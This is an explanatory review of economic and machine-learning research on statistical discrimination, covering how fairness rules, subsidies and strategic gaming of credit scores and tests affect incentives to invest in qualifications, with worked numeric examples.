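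B loses in that last case because the requirement to hire at equal rates makes each group's outcome depend on the other's. As *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out, the two groups in Coate and Loury's model don't otherwise affect each other, so A could move to the better outcome without harming B.

The effect of repealing the law depends on how much of A is qualified by then. Employers choose to be lenient, hiring people with unclear results, once a third of a group is qualified. In the example where A is a tenth of the workforce and the job is worth 1, repeal after one cohort, when 30% of A is qualified, sends the group back to 20%. Repeal at 40% helps A, because employers stop hiring people who fail but keep hiring those with unclear results, and training rises to 60%. But if a bad hire cost employers 1.5 instead of 1, they would choose to be lenient only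 once 43% of a group was qualified. A would still settle at 40% under the law, so repeal would return it to 20%. Zhu's *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (2024) describes this return of the original discrimination. According to *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), Coate and Loury argue that the policy may need to be permanent.

The policy's effects differ across other models. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* cites work by Moro and Norman in which wages adjust and the policy may not benefit the target group. In the paper's own model, men and women choose occupations, and a quota that equalises their shares of the high-tech sector leaves only steady states in which the sexes behave alike. The paper did not determine whether or how the market would reach such a state.

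### One standard for both groups

Equal hiring rates fail in the example because employers can meet them with unequal standards. Zhu (2023), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, proposes regulating the standard instead, meaning how much more typical of qualified people than of unqualified people an applicant's evidence has to be. (Requiring equal incentives would not do, because an employer that hired everyone in B and no one in A would give both groups the same incentive, namely none.)

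A regulator can't see what standard a human manager applies, but when an employer uses machine learning, its beliefs are recorded as predictions that a regulator can write a rule about. Under Zhu's rule, called common identity, the employer computes two probabilities that an applicant is qualified, one treating the applicant as a member of A and the other as a member of B, and averages them with fixed weights. It must then hire everyone whose average exceeds a single cut-off.

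When 20% of A and 60% of B are trained, a person with an unclear result has a 33% chance of being qualified if they are in A and a 75% chance if they are in B. With equal weights, everybody with an unclear result gets a score of 54%. The employer can hire all of them or none, but it can no longer hire only those in B.

Hiding group membership from the algorithm may not make the employer treat the groups equally. Suppose 90% of the unclear applicants from one school belong to A, compared with 10% of those from another, and the school reveals nothing else about skill. An algorithm that doesn't see the group would estimate a 38% chance of being qualified for the first school's applicants and 71% for the second's. The employer would reject the first school's applicants and hire the second's, so it would still treat the groups differently. The fixed weights in Zhu's rule give both schools' applicants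 a 54% chance.

Zhu proves that, when predictions are accurate and the groups start out identical, the rule leaves only equilibria with equal standards. He also finds that the rule still works to a significant extent when the data are biased in some common ways, for instance when one group's features look worse at the same level of qualification. But equal standards can leave both groups training at a low rate. In the example, the employer hires the unclear applicants if A makes up less than two-thirds of the workforce, and both groups then train at 60%. If A's share is larger, the employer rejects them, and both groups train at 20%.

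### A temporary rule at the point of entry

A fairness rule would be easier to defend if it could safely end. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), employers underestimate minority workers because they have hired too few to learn how good they are. A temporary measure such as the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview minority candidates, provides the missing data and can then end. This remedy suits cases where employers are mistaken, but in Coate and Loury's market their low opinion is accurate, so more data would not change it.

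Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, argue for a temporary rule when the groups' qualifications actually differ. People in their model pass through two labour markets.

1. Before starting work, each person chooses how much education to get. It costs more for less able people and for members of a group with a poor reputation. Ability is distributed identically in the two groups.
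2. Firms fill temporary skilled jobs on the basis of education, and must hire equal shares of each group. Anyone they reject is shut out of skilled work for good.
3. People in these jobs decide whether to make an effort, which costs less if they are qualified. Effort makes a good result more likely.
4. Workers move on to permanent jobs, where firms face no fairness rule. These firms look at each person's individual reputation, the share of recent results that were good, and hire those whose record is close to what steady effort would produce. They make an allowance for bad luck, which shrinks as the record gets longer.
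5. A group's reputation is the share of all its members who have recently produced good results. It determines what education costs the next generation.

With parity at the second step, firms require less education from group A. Firms hire the same share of each group, and only the most able people in each group find the required education worth getting, so the entrants from both groups are equally able. The only difference is that fewer of A's entrants are qualified, because they have had less education.

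Work then narrows this difference. Suppose effort gives a 90% chance of a good result. Without effort the chance is 50% for a qualified worker and 20% for an unqualified one. If 80% of qualified and 40% of unqualified workers make the effort, their overall success rates are

qualified: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%,

unqualified: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%.

Suppose 80% of B's entrants and 50% of A's are qualified. Then 75% of B's entrants and 65% of A's produce good results, so a 30-point gap in qualifications becomes a gap of about 10 points in results. The groups' reputations move closer together, education becomes cheaper for A's next generation relative to B's, and the gap in qualifications shrinks too. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to the same reputation from any starting point, by which time firms would hire equal shares without the rule.

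If firms instead applied one education threshold to everyone, perhaps 40% of B and 20% of A would get in. Even if three-quarters of the entrants from each group did well, they would make up 30% of B but only 15% of A. A's reputation would stay low, and its next generation would face the same high costs.

The lower threshold doesn't destroy A's incentives the way it did in Coate and Loury's market. Firms observe education directly, so a person who gets none can't be hired because of a lucky test result. And anyone hired with less education still has to build a good record to keep skilled work. If the first job were the whole reward and employers saw only a noisy test, the lower threshold could again destroy A's incentives.

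The convergence proof also depends on an assumption about education, namely that a gap in reputation produces a gap in qualifications no larger than itself. In the example, the two groups would not converge if the feedback magnified the reputation gap by about three times or more.

Hu and Chen show that if there is unmet demand for skilled workers, the equal outcome leaves nobody worse off than unconstrained hiring does, because more good workers can enter without pushing wages down. Parity keeps some people in B out of the first market, and they lose the temporary job, but Hu and Chen argue that they would not have won permanent skilled jobs anyway. If demand is limited, A's gains can lower the wage for everyone. Hu and Chen also warn that hiring may not look fair by any definition while the groups are converging.

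### Separate rules for each group

When qualifications show up differently in the evidence for different groups, a single rule can discourage one group from investing even if nobody has a low opinion of it. In the admissions example from the previous section, the test score that separated qualified from unqualified applicants was 0.5 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2. With one threshold for both groups, the investment rates in groups 1 and 2 were either 50% and 31% or 20% and 50%. If the college uses each group's own dividing score as its threshold, it makes no mistakes, and half of each group invests.

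Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that if a perfect rule exists for each group, decoupling (using a separate rule for each group) never lowers any group's investment. In that case, it also raises at least one group's investment if no single rule is perfect for everyone.

Without perfect rules, decoupling can remove a disadvantaged group's reason to invest. Suppose the lender sees high, medium and low scores and accepts nobody from a population in which fewer than 17% are qualified. In group A 10% are qualified, and in an equally large group B 32% are. Under a common rule, the lender uses the average, which B's higher rate raises to 21%, and lends to high scorers in both groups. Qualifying therefore improves the chances of people in A too, and 32% of A's next cohort invests. Under separate rules, the lender looks at A alone and rejects all its members, so they have no reason to invest.

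Separate rules can also weaken the incentive to invest in a group that starts with a high share of qualified members. If 90% of A were qualified, a separate rule would accept everyone in the group, so its members would again gain nothing by investing. Under the common rule, the average qualified share across the groups would be 61%, and the lender would stay selective.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues used FICO data to simulate how decoupling, or using a separate decision rule for each group, affects investment. They treated credit scores as if they resulted from investment. When investment costs were spread evenly within each racial group, decoupling raised the final qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, all by less than 3 percentage points. The effects were large in simulations of Asian and Hispanic borrowers with two-peaked cost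 distributions, which the researchers had chosen to produce several equilibria. If qualification rates started too low or too high in these simulations, one of the two groups ended up investing far less under separate rules than under a common one.

Nobody can tell from credit scores alone which assumption about costs is closer to the truth. A lender considering separate rules would need to know how investment costs vary within each group, which is much harder to find out than how well its scores predict repayment.

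### Subsidising the cost of investment

A subsidy does not require a change in the decision rule. The relevant kind lowers the cost of becoming qualified, such as tuition, rather than the cost of merely getting a higher score.

Subsidies can be valuable when a disadvantaged group's higher costs have also led the institution to neglect it. In the previous section's example with letters of recommendation, group A's costs ran from 0 to 2.5, and the college always weighted the evidence in the way that suited group B. Only 10% of A invested. A subsidy that cut A's costs by 36%, to a maximum of 1.6, would raise this to 16% under the same weights. It would also make another equilibrium possible, in which the college uses the weights that suit A. In that equilibrium, 31% of A and 25% of B would invest, so A would have more qualified members and the college would have no reason to switch back.

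The subsidy alone would not trigger that switch, because B starts out well ahead. Triggering it would take something else, such as a temporary rule about which weights to use. B would also lose heavily from the switch, since half its members invest under the present weights. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a large enough subsidy for A raises A's investment in every equilibrium, but some of those equilibria are worse for B.

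They prove a weaker result for institutions without a perfect rule. If a subsidy lowers costs throughout a group, there is a new equilibrium with more investment than before, but the group may never reach it. A subsidy can overshoot, as it does with the lender who sees three levels of score, if half the population is replaced each round. With costs running up to 1, 32% of the group is qualified in the long run. If a subsidy lowers the maximum to 0.4, the figure is 80%. Now lower it a little further, to about 0.36. The qualification rate climbs past 83%, at which point the lender accepts everybody and the next cohort has no reason to invest. The rate then repeats this sequence:

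42% → 66% → 78% → 84% → 42%.

Its average is 67.5%, so the more generous subsidy produces fewer qualified people.

In the FICO simulation, Liu, Wilson and colleagues varied the average investment cost for Black borrowers and kept it at 0.6 for everyone else. Lowering the cost raised the group's final qualification rate under both common and separate rules, but lowering it below 0.35 reduced the rate. At 0.30 with separate rules, the group's qualification rate cycled, and the reported figure is the average over the cycle. Large subsidies for Black borrowers also reduced investment by some other groups.

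Overshooting is probably rare in practice, since it requires a subsidy so successful that the institution stops checking qualifications. A more ordinary objection is that the comparison of equilibria includes the institution's gains from better applicants but not the cost of the subsidy.

### Equal error rates

Equalised odds gives two groups the same improvement in their chances when they qualify, and Jung and colleagues find it the best rule for a court that wants as little crime as possible. In their proof, a group's crime rate falls as the disincentive rises, where

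disincentive = Pr(convicted | guilty) − Pr(convicted | innocent).

Convicting on a given kind of evidence strengthens the disincentive to commit crime if guilty people produce that evidence more often than innocent people do, and otherwise weakens it. To maximize the disincentive, the court should therefore convict on exactly the kinds of evidence that are more common among the guilty. This rule doesn't depend on the group's crime rate or its members' reasons for committing crimes. If the two groups have the same rates of each kind of evidence among the guilty and among the innocent, the same rule is best for both and has the same error rates in each.

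Suppose the evidence looks like this:

| Evidence | Guilty people | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 2% |
| Moderate | 30% | 8% |
| Weak | 20% | 90% |

Convicting on strong or moderate evidence gives a disincentive to crime of 80 − 10 = 70 points in each group. If 10% of one group and 40% of the other commit crimes, moderate evidence means a 29% chance of guilt in the first group and 71% in the second. A court that maximizes accuracy would therefore convict on moderate evidence only in the second group, which lowers the disincentive in the first to 48 points.

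The crime-minimising court deters more crime, but it convicts 10% of innocent people in the first group instead of 2%. Jung and colleagues' objective includes wrongful convictions only through their effect on behaviour, which many people would find hard to accept in a court. In hiring, the corresponding error is employing an unsuitable person.

Their result applies to an institution that already wants to change behaviour. Requiring a profit-seeking employer to satisfy equalised odds makes incentives equal across groups but doesn't necessarily raise them. In the example with the three-result test, an employer could comply by being lenient with both groups or strict with both. It chooses leniency if group A makes up less than two-thirds of the workforce, as under Zhu's rule.

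Jung and colleagues also model police choosing whom to search. The best rule still has equal error rates among the people searched, but the groups may face different incentives if police search one group more. If police search 20% of one group and 10% of another, the disincentive of 70 points shrinks to 14 in the first group and 7 in the second. An employer would also create unequal incentives if it assessed everyone it interviewed fairly but seldom interviewed people from one group.

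If evidence works differently in the two groups, requiring equal error rates can weaken the disincentive to commit crime. Suppose the best rule for one group has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the best rule for the other has rates of 70% and 10%. Both rules give a disincentive of 60 points, the difference between the two rates. Forcing the error rates to match would weaken the disincentive for at least one group, so it is better here to equalise the disincentives. But if the best available disincentives are 70 and 50 points, equalising them would mean cutting the first to 50. Jung and colleagues identify conditions under which equalising just one of the error rates leads to less crime than equalising disincentives in such cases.

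One practical argument for using error rates is that a regulator can measure them without identifying the borderline cases in each group. But the regulator can do this only if someone eventually learns who was qualified, including among the people the institution rejected.

### Do identical groups end up behaving identically?

*Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning* (Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of fairness methods based on the incentives they create. The test considers two groups that start out identical and get the same payoffs from the same decisions, and an algorithm trained on data that are biased against one of them. The algorithm has "strategic best-response fairness" if the two groups nevertheless behave identically in equilibrium. Any remaining difference in behaviour is due to the algorithm, and it will bias the data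 for the next version.

The conference version, *Strategic Best Response Fairness in Fair Machine Learning* (2022), shows that many existing fairness methods can equalise predictions while creating a lasting difference in behaviour. *Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions* says that methods based on equalised odds are an exception and can reduce differences in behaviour, but that they are unusable in many practical settings. It proposes an algorithm that doesn't use group membership explicitly and is meant to reduce disparities in both predictions and behaviour.

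The example with the three-result test illustrates the distinction. The two groups differ only in the share of members trained at the start, which is 20% in one and 60% in the other. Group A is a tenth of the workforce, and the job is worth 1.

| Rule | Long-run share who train, A / B | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% / 60% | No |
| Demographic parity | 40% / 60% | No |
| Equal opportunity | 60% / 60% | Yes |
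| Equalised odds | 60% / 60% | Yes |
| Equal treatment | 60% / 60% | Yes |

Equal opportunity does well here because both groups take the same test. To give qualified people the same chance in both groups, the employer must use the same standard for both, which also equalises the chances of unqualified people. Equal treatment does well because the test result gives no information about a person's group. Equal treatment could fail if applicants came from schools with different mixes of the two groups, as in the earlier example.

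Two groups can pass the test by behaving identically and still have a poor outcome, for example if only 20% of each group trains. The test also does not cover groups that face different costs, which would behave differently even if they were treated identically. A subsidy addresses that difference in costs more directly than any constraint on decisions.

### The interventions compared

| Intervention | How it changes the return to investing | When it succeeds | How it can fail |
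|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hiring rates | Makes employers hire more of the disadvantaged group, which can reward training or make it unnecessary | Employers comply by hiring promising applicants they used to reject | Employers hire people who failed the test, or become strict with everyone |
| Common score for both groups | Ties both groups to one standard | Predictions are accurate enough, and a lenient standard is profitable overall | Both groups face the same discouraging standard |
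| Temporary parity at entry | Gives more people a chance to build a record, which lowers the next generation's costs | Later jobs reward performance, and reputation gaps don't magnify qualification gaps | The feedback is too strong, or extra skilled workers push wages down |
| Separate rules | Can make decisions more accurate within each group | A perfect or nearly perfect rule exists for each group | The institution writes off a group with few qualified members, or accepts everyone in a group with many |
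| Subsidy for investment | Lowers the cost of qualifying | The institution stays selective | Investment overshoots and cycles, or the other group invests less |
| Equal error rates | Gives both groups the same improvement in their chances | Evidence is equally reliable in both groups, and both are assessed equally often | Incentives are equal but weak, or the rule worsens decisions about one group |

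## When do people game the score instead of improving?

The investment models assume that people can improve their chances only by becoming better qualified, but people can raise many scores more easily without doing so. Someone with a poor credit record could take out a credit-builder loan, which the lender keeps in a locked account while she pays the instalments. If she gets used to paying on time, her score rises and she becomes a better borrower. She could instead rent a tradeline, which means paying a stranger to list her as an authorised user of an old credit card with a good record. This raises her score without making her more likely to repay a loan.

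Renting the tradeline is gaming, because it changes only her features, the facts about her that the lender sees.

### Guarding against gaming

Research on strategic classification models gaming as a two-step game. The institution announces its rule, and people then change their features if they value acceptance more than what they must give up to make the change. An institution that expects this can account for it when choosing the rule.

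Suppose a lender gains as much from a good borrower as it loses on a bad one, and scores give the percentage chance of repayment. The lender wants to lend to everyone whose true score is at least 50. Each extra point costs an applicant a twentieth of what the loan is worth to them, so nobody will add more than 20 points. With the threshold at 50, everyone with a true score of 30 or more gets a loan. If the lender raises the threshold to 70, only people with true scores of 50 or more will reach it, and the lender makes the same decisions as it would without gaming.

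The applicants are not in the same position as before. Someone with a true score of 60 now spends half the value of the loan on getting it, and someone at 50 spends all of it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden:

social burden = average cost of reaching the threshold, among people who are qualified.

The average includes people for whom the cost is not worth paying. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the burden is 21% of the loan's value at a threshold of 50 and 57% at a threshold of 70. Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy and burden conflict whenever a higher chance of repayment always costs more to reach. Any threshold that is more accurate than the one the institution would use if nobody gamed the score is higher and increases the burden.

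The lender could stop partway, at a threshold of 60. The people who game their scores up to exactly 60 have true scores between 40 and 60, and half of them repay. A lender that judges applicants by how often people at each score repay therefore has no reason to change the threshold. The burden here is 36%. An aid organisation choosing whom to help after a disaster might prefer such a compromise, because the people in greatest need may also find it hardest to prove their need.

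The same threshold can burden one group much more than another. Suppose group A pays 1.5 times as much as group B for each point, and the groups are otherwise identical. The gap between their burdens is then half of B's burden, and raising the threshold from 50 to 70 widens it from 10% of the loan's value to 29%. A gap can also arise when points cost everyone the same. In the FICO data, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* finds that the gap in burden between these two groups grows as the threshold rises, whatever cost per point it assumes.

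Differences in how easily groups can game the score also bring back errors that the higher threshold was meant to remove. Members of A can add only about 13 points, so a threshold of 70 shuts out those with true scores between 50 and 57. A threshold of 63 would sort group A correctly, but would let in members of B with true scores as low as 43. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that any sensible single threshold can err only by accepting unqualified people from the group that games more easily or rejecting qualified people from the other group.

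### When a subsidy for gaming backfires

An institution might respond by paying part of group A's costs. Hu and colleagues consider a subsidy for gaming, unlike the subsidies in the previous section, which paid for real qualifications. For example, a college might help applicants pay for test-preparation courses, which in this model raise scores without teaching anything useful.

In one of the paper's examples, scores without preparation are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Members of A are qualified if that score is at least 0.3, and members of B if it is at least 0.4, which could happen if the test underrates A. The costs in the last two rows below follow from the paper's formulas, with a college place worth 1.

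| | No subsidy | College pays 44% of A's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Errors | Accepts unqualified members of B from 0.272 up | Rejects qualified members of A below 0.348 |
| Cost of getting in for a member of A at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Cost of getting in for a member of A at 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 |

The higher threshold keeps out B's unqualified applicants. Without the subsidy, it would also have shut out members of A with scores up to 0.43, and the college would have lost more than it gained. The subsidy makes the higher threshold worthwhile for the college, but A's applicants then spend more on the extra points than the subsidy saves them. B's applicants have to reach the same threshold with no help, so the college is better off but nobody in either group is.

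Hu and colleagues do not claim that such subsidies always backfire. A college could avoid the problem by offering the subsidy without changing its decisions.

### Fairness reversal

A fairness rule can fail even if gaming is equally hard for everybody. Suppose a lender must use one threshold for everybody. The table shows the share of each group with a true score at or above each level.

| True score at least | Group B | Group A | Gap |
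|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 60 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 50 | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| 40 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 30 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

An ordinary lender uses a score threshold of 60. Another lender uses 70 because a fairness rule limits its gap in selection rates to 10 percentage points. If everyone can add up to 20 points to their score by gaming, the ordinary lender in effect accepts people from 40 upwards, and its gap is 20 percentage points. The lender that follows the fairness rule in effect accepts people from 50 upwards, and its gap is 35 percentage points.

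The difference comes from people with true scores in the 40s, who make up 25% of A and 10% of B. By gaming, they can reach the ordinary threshold but not the stricter one. The stricter threshold had reduced the gap by rejecting people in the 60s, who come disproportionately from B, and gaming gets all of them accepted.

*Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) calls this a fairness reversal. It proves that, for a single score and under mild conditions on how the groups' scores compare, some range of gaming ability produces a reversal if and only if the fairness rule raised the threshold. If people could add only 10 points in this example, there would be no reversal, because the gap would be 35 points for the ordinary lender and 25 for the other. There would also be no reversal if the lender met the rule by lowering its threshold to 30, since gaming would only bring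 in the remaining members of A.

They also prove that the stricter rule can become the more accurate one when people game the score, because fewer unqualified people can meet it. A fairness rule may then improve accuracy and worsen fairness, the opposite of what its designers expected.

Estornell and colleagues simulated gaming on real datasets. Reversals were common when algorithms used many features to predict who would pass the bar exam or which communities had high crime. They were infrequent in data on reoffending, where the most predictive features were less closely tied to race. Because the gaming was simulated, the experiments show that real data often have the properties that produce reversals, but not how often reversals happen in practice.

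### When a fairness rule encourages gaming

A lender that may set a threshold for each group can meet a fairness rule by moving both thresholds, which changes how much gaming pays. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, model unqualified people who imitate qualified ones, for instance by paying someone else to sit an exam. The stand-in passes at the true positive rate, while the person who hired them would have passed at the false positive rate. Cheating therefore pays when

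reward × (true positive rate − false positive rate) > cost of cheating.

The left side is the same as in the condition for investing in qualifications. A more accurate test gives people equal and stronger reasons to study and to hire a stand-in, so the choice between them depends on their costs.

Suppose an exam works as follows, the reward is 1, and the cost of cheating varies evenly from 0 to 1 across people.

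| Threshold | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass without cheating | Unqualified people who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 15% | 45% |
| Medium | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| Fairly lenient | 93% | 60% | 33% |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 25% |

Cheating is most tempting when the passing threshold is at a medium level. On a stricter exam, even a stand-in taking it for someone else often fails, and a more lenient exam is easy to pass honestly.

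Suppose 40% of group A and 80% of group B are qualified, and the institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. If it takes cheating into account and faces no fairness rule, it does best with the strict threshold for A and the lenient one for B. Both groups take the same exam, so equal opportunity requires the same threshold for both. If B is 80% of the population, the institution chooses the fairly lenient threshold, and cheating falls from 45% to 33% in A and rises from 25% to 33% in B. If B is only 40% of the population, the institution chooses the medium threshold, and half of the unqualified people in each group cheat.

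Zhang and colleagues prove that a fairness rule can also discourage cheating in both groups when most people in both are qualified, or when most in both are unqualified. If one group is mostly qualified and the other mostly unqualified, and scores are equally informative about each, equal opportunity never discourages cheating in both, though demographic parity can.

When an institution adjusts its thresholds for cheating, that alone can widen the gap between groups. In the example, the institution would use the fairly lenient threshold for B if it ignored cheating. If it expects cheating, it uses the lenient threshold for B, where fewer people cheat, and stays strict with A, so the gap in true positive rates grows from 33 points to 35. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency for Black borrowers compared with white borrowers in their FICO simulations. They had no data on what gaming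 costs, so they assumed a range of costs. Under some of these, a fairness rule increased gaming in both groups.

### Choosing between improving and gaming

In these models people can game or do nothing. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, add the option of improving. Each action raises the score by an uncertain amount, and a person picks the one with the highest payoff:

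payoff = rise in the chance of acceptance − cost.

They estimate from published evidence on credit scores that improving adds 45 to 85 points and gaming adds 7 to 45. They set the cost of improving at 0.3 of the value of acceptance and the cost of gaming at 0.2. To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume every gain within each range is equally likely. We consider someone with a score of 615.

| Threshold | Points short | Chance of success, gaming / improving | Payoff, gaming / improving | Best choice |
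|---|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 0 | Already accepted | −0.20 / −0.30 | Do nothing |
| 620 | 5 | 100% / 100% | 0.80 / 0.70 | Game |
| 630 | 15 | 79% / 100% | 0.59 / 0.70 | Improve |
| 700 | 85 | 0% / 0% | −0.20 / −0.30 | Do nothing |

At a threshold of 630, gaming succeeds if it adds at least 15 points, and the probability of that is (45 − 15)/(45 − 7) = 79%. In general, people less than 11 points short will game, those between 11 and 73 points short will improve, and those further away will give up. If improving cost 0.6, people up to 22 points short would game, and those more than 61 points short would give up. A group that finds it harder to improve will therefore game more, even if its members are no more willing to cheat.

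Raising the threshold from 620 to 630 leads this applicant to improve instead of gaming the score. A stricter rule can therefore have a benefit that Milli and colleagues' model omits, because nobody in their model can become better qualified. But if a fairness rule lowers the threshold for her disadvantaged group from 630 to 620, she goes back to gaming. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under fairly restrictive conditions, that such a rule reduces improvement in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged one.

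In a FICO simulation, a lender that ignored people's responses ended up with fewer qualified Black applicants under either parity or equal opportunity than under no fairness rule. Under parity, a lender that anticipated the responses lowered the threshold for Black applicants much less, and more of them became qualified.

The simulation probably makes improvement look too easy. It rescales credit scores to run from 0 to 1 and lets improving add 0.45 to 0.85, which is roughly 250 to 470 FICO points, compared with 45 to 85 in the evidence. So hardly anyone is too far below the threshold to try. The simulation also assumes that improving always makes a person qualified, which a credit-builder loan probably can't guarantee. With realistic gains, a high threshold would lead many more people to give up, and lowering it could put it within reach for some of them.

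Lenders may be able to discourage gaming without giving up much profit. In an example from *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), a decision-maker substantially reduces both gaming and unfairness, at a slight cost, by changing how much weight it puts on different outcomes.

### Does secrecy help?

People can't adapt precisely to a scoring rule they can't see, which is one reason lenders keep their formulas secret. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies how much of the rule an institution should reveal if it cares about the gap between groups. In the model, each person receives a noisy signal of how much each feature counts.

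In a simple example, one feature adds one point of score per unit, and each point is worth 1 to the applicant. Changing the feature by *d* units costs *d*²/2 in group B and *d*² in group A. If people know the rule, members of B raise the feature by one unit and gain 0.5 after costs, while members of A raise it by half a unit and gain 0.25.

Now suppose that half of each group believes the feature counts double, the other half believes it doesn't count at all, and everyone takes the signal at face value. People in B who believe it counts double change the feature by two units, which earns them two points but takes effort worth two points. Their counterparts in A change it by one unit, which earns them one point and takes effort worth one point. Everyone else does nothing. The gap in net gains disappears because nobody gains anything on net, but the gap in scores is still half a point on average.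 With even more noise, B would do worse than A on net, because people who can change their features more easily waste more effort when they act on a mistaken belief.

People who know the signal is unreliable will rely partly on their prior beliefs. Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap in net gains is then often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. Suppose people's prior beliefs are centred on the truth with a standard deviation of 1. The gap is 0.25 if the institution reveals everything, and about 0.19 if the noise in the signal also has a standard deviation of 1. It returns to 0.25 if the signal is worthless, because everybody ignores it. However, an institution that hides part of its rule to narrow the gap leaves both groups worse off than they would be with full disclosure.

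Secrecy can also hurt the institution. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, the institution can make several times as many mistakes as it would with a public rule. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) describes how hiding only the fairness rule leads to the rejection of qualified people, but publishing it invites a reversal.

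These comparisons mostly assume that both groups know equally little. But salaried workers may understand how a lender treats steady income, while gig workers may know more about how it treats irregular earnings. Avasarala and colleagues show that a disclosure policy is guaranteed to close the gap in score gains, whatever the rule, only if the disadvantaged group already understands the whole rule and the advantaged group does not. They expect this to be rare.

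## How do fairness rules change what a firm spends on accuracy?

A fairness rule limits what a lender can do with better predictions, so it also affects how much the lender will pay for them.

Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to encourage spending on accuracy, because the rule makes a firm bear more of the cost when it is unsure about a group. In Fu and colleagues' model, however, a firm spends less on accuracy under equal opportunity than under equal treatment, sometimes so much less that fewer of the protected group's good applicants get loans.

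### A firm that pays to tell applicants apart

The firm chooses a level of accuracy, *s*, at a cost C(*s*) that rises faster as *s* grows. If it spends nothing, good and bad applicants both have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it spends something, good applicants score between γ*s* and 1, and bad ones between 0 and 1 − γ*s*. Anyone above 1 − γ*s* must then be good, and anyone below γ*s* must be bad. Scores in between don't help the firm tell good applicants from bad ones, like the unclear result in Coate and Loury's test.

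The separation rate γ is lower for the protected group (P) than for the regular group (R), so the same spending reveals less about P. With a threshold *t* in the unclear range,

true positive rate = (1 − *t*)/(1 − γ*s*),

false positive rate = (1 − γ*s* − *t*)/(1 − γ*s*).

Let G be what the firm would gain by accepting all of a group's good applicants, and L what it would lose by accepting all the bad ones. Its profit is then

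(G_R × TPR_R − L_R × FPR_R) + (G_P × TPR_P − L_P × FPR_P) − C(*s*),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Fu and colleagues assume that L is at least as large as G in both groups, so a firm that accepted everybody would not make money.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, half of them good. A good borrower earns the firm 1 and a bad one costs it 1.5, so G is 50 and L is 75. The separation rates are 1 for the regular group and 0.8 for the protected group. At an accuracy of 0.4, the two rules work out as follows:

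| Rule | Threshold, R / P | True positive rate, R / P | False positive rate, R / P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0.60 / 0.60 | 67% / 59% | 0% / 12% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.60 / 0.55 | 67% / 67% | 0% / 20% |

### Why equal opportunity lowers the return to accuracy

To close the gap of 8 percentage points in true positive rates, the firm has to accept more protected applicants with unclear scores. That brings in about four more good borrowers and four more bad ones, at a net loss of 2. In general, at the same accuracy,

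profit under equal treatment − profit under equal opportunity = (L_P − G_P) × gap in true positive rates under equal treatment.

The gap between the two groups' true positive rates under equal treatment grows with accuracy, and so does the cost of closing it. At an accuracy of 0.2, the rates are 25% and 24%, and closing the gap costs the firm only 0.3. Doubling accuracy to 0.4 adds 33.1 to the firm's revenue under equal treatment but 31.4 under equal opportunity. Fu and colleagues compare this lower return to a tax on learning. The firm buys accuracy until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, so it buys less under equal opportunity. The return on accuracy is the same under both rules if the separation rates are equal, or if L_P equals G_P.

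The result also holds for other rules that require a lower threshold for the protected group. The firm spends less on accuracy when the required difference between thresholds is larger.

Equal treatment also lowers the return to accuracy compared with no rule. In the example, an unconstrained firm would set the protected group's threshold at 0.68 and accept none of that group's bad applicants. Under equal treatment, the firm uses a common threshold of 0.60 and accepts some of them.

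### A lower threshold against a less accurate algorithm

Equal opportunity lowers the threshold for the protected group, so the firm admits more of the group's good applicants. But the rule also leads the firm to buy less accuracy, which leaves more of these applicants with unclear scores and makes the firm raise its thresholds.

To compare the two effects, Fu and colleagues use a particular cost formula, which in this example is C(*s*) = 80*s*/(1 − *s*). The table shows the protected group's true positive rate when the firm loses slightly more on a bad borrower than it earns on a good one, and when it loses 50% more.

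| Loss on a bad borrower | Accuracy under equal treatment / equal opportunity | Equal treatment | Equal opportunity, accuracy unchanged | Equal opportunity, accuracy chosen again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 37% | 40% | 22% |

In the safer market, the protected group gains more from the lower threshold than it loses from the reduced accuracy. In the riskier market, each additional protected borrower costs the firm more on average, so the firm cuts accuracy by over a third and the protected group is worse off. The regular group is worse off in both markets. Its true positive rate falls from 74% to 68% in the safer market and from 40% to 22% in the riskier one.

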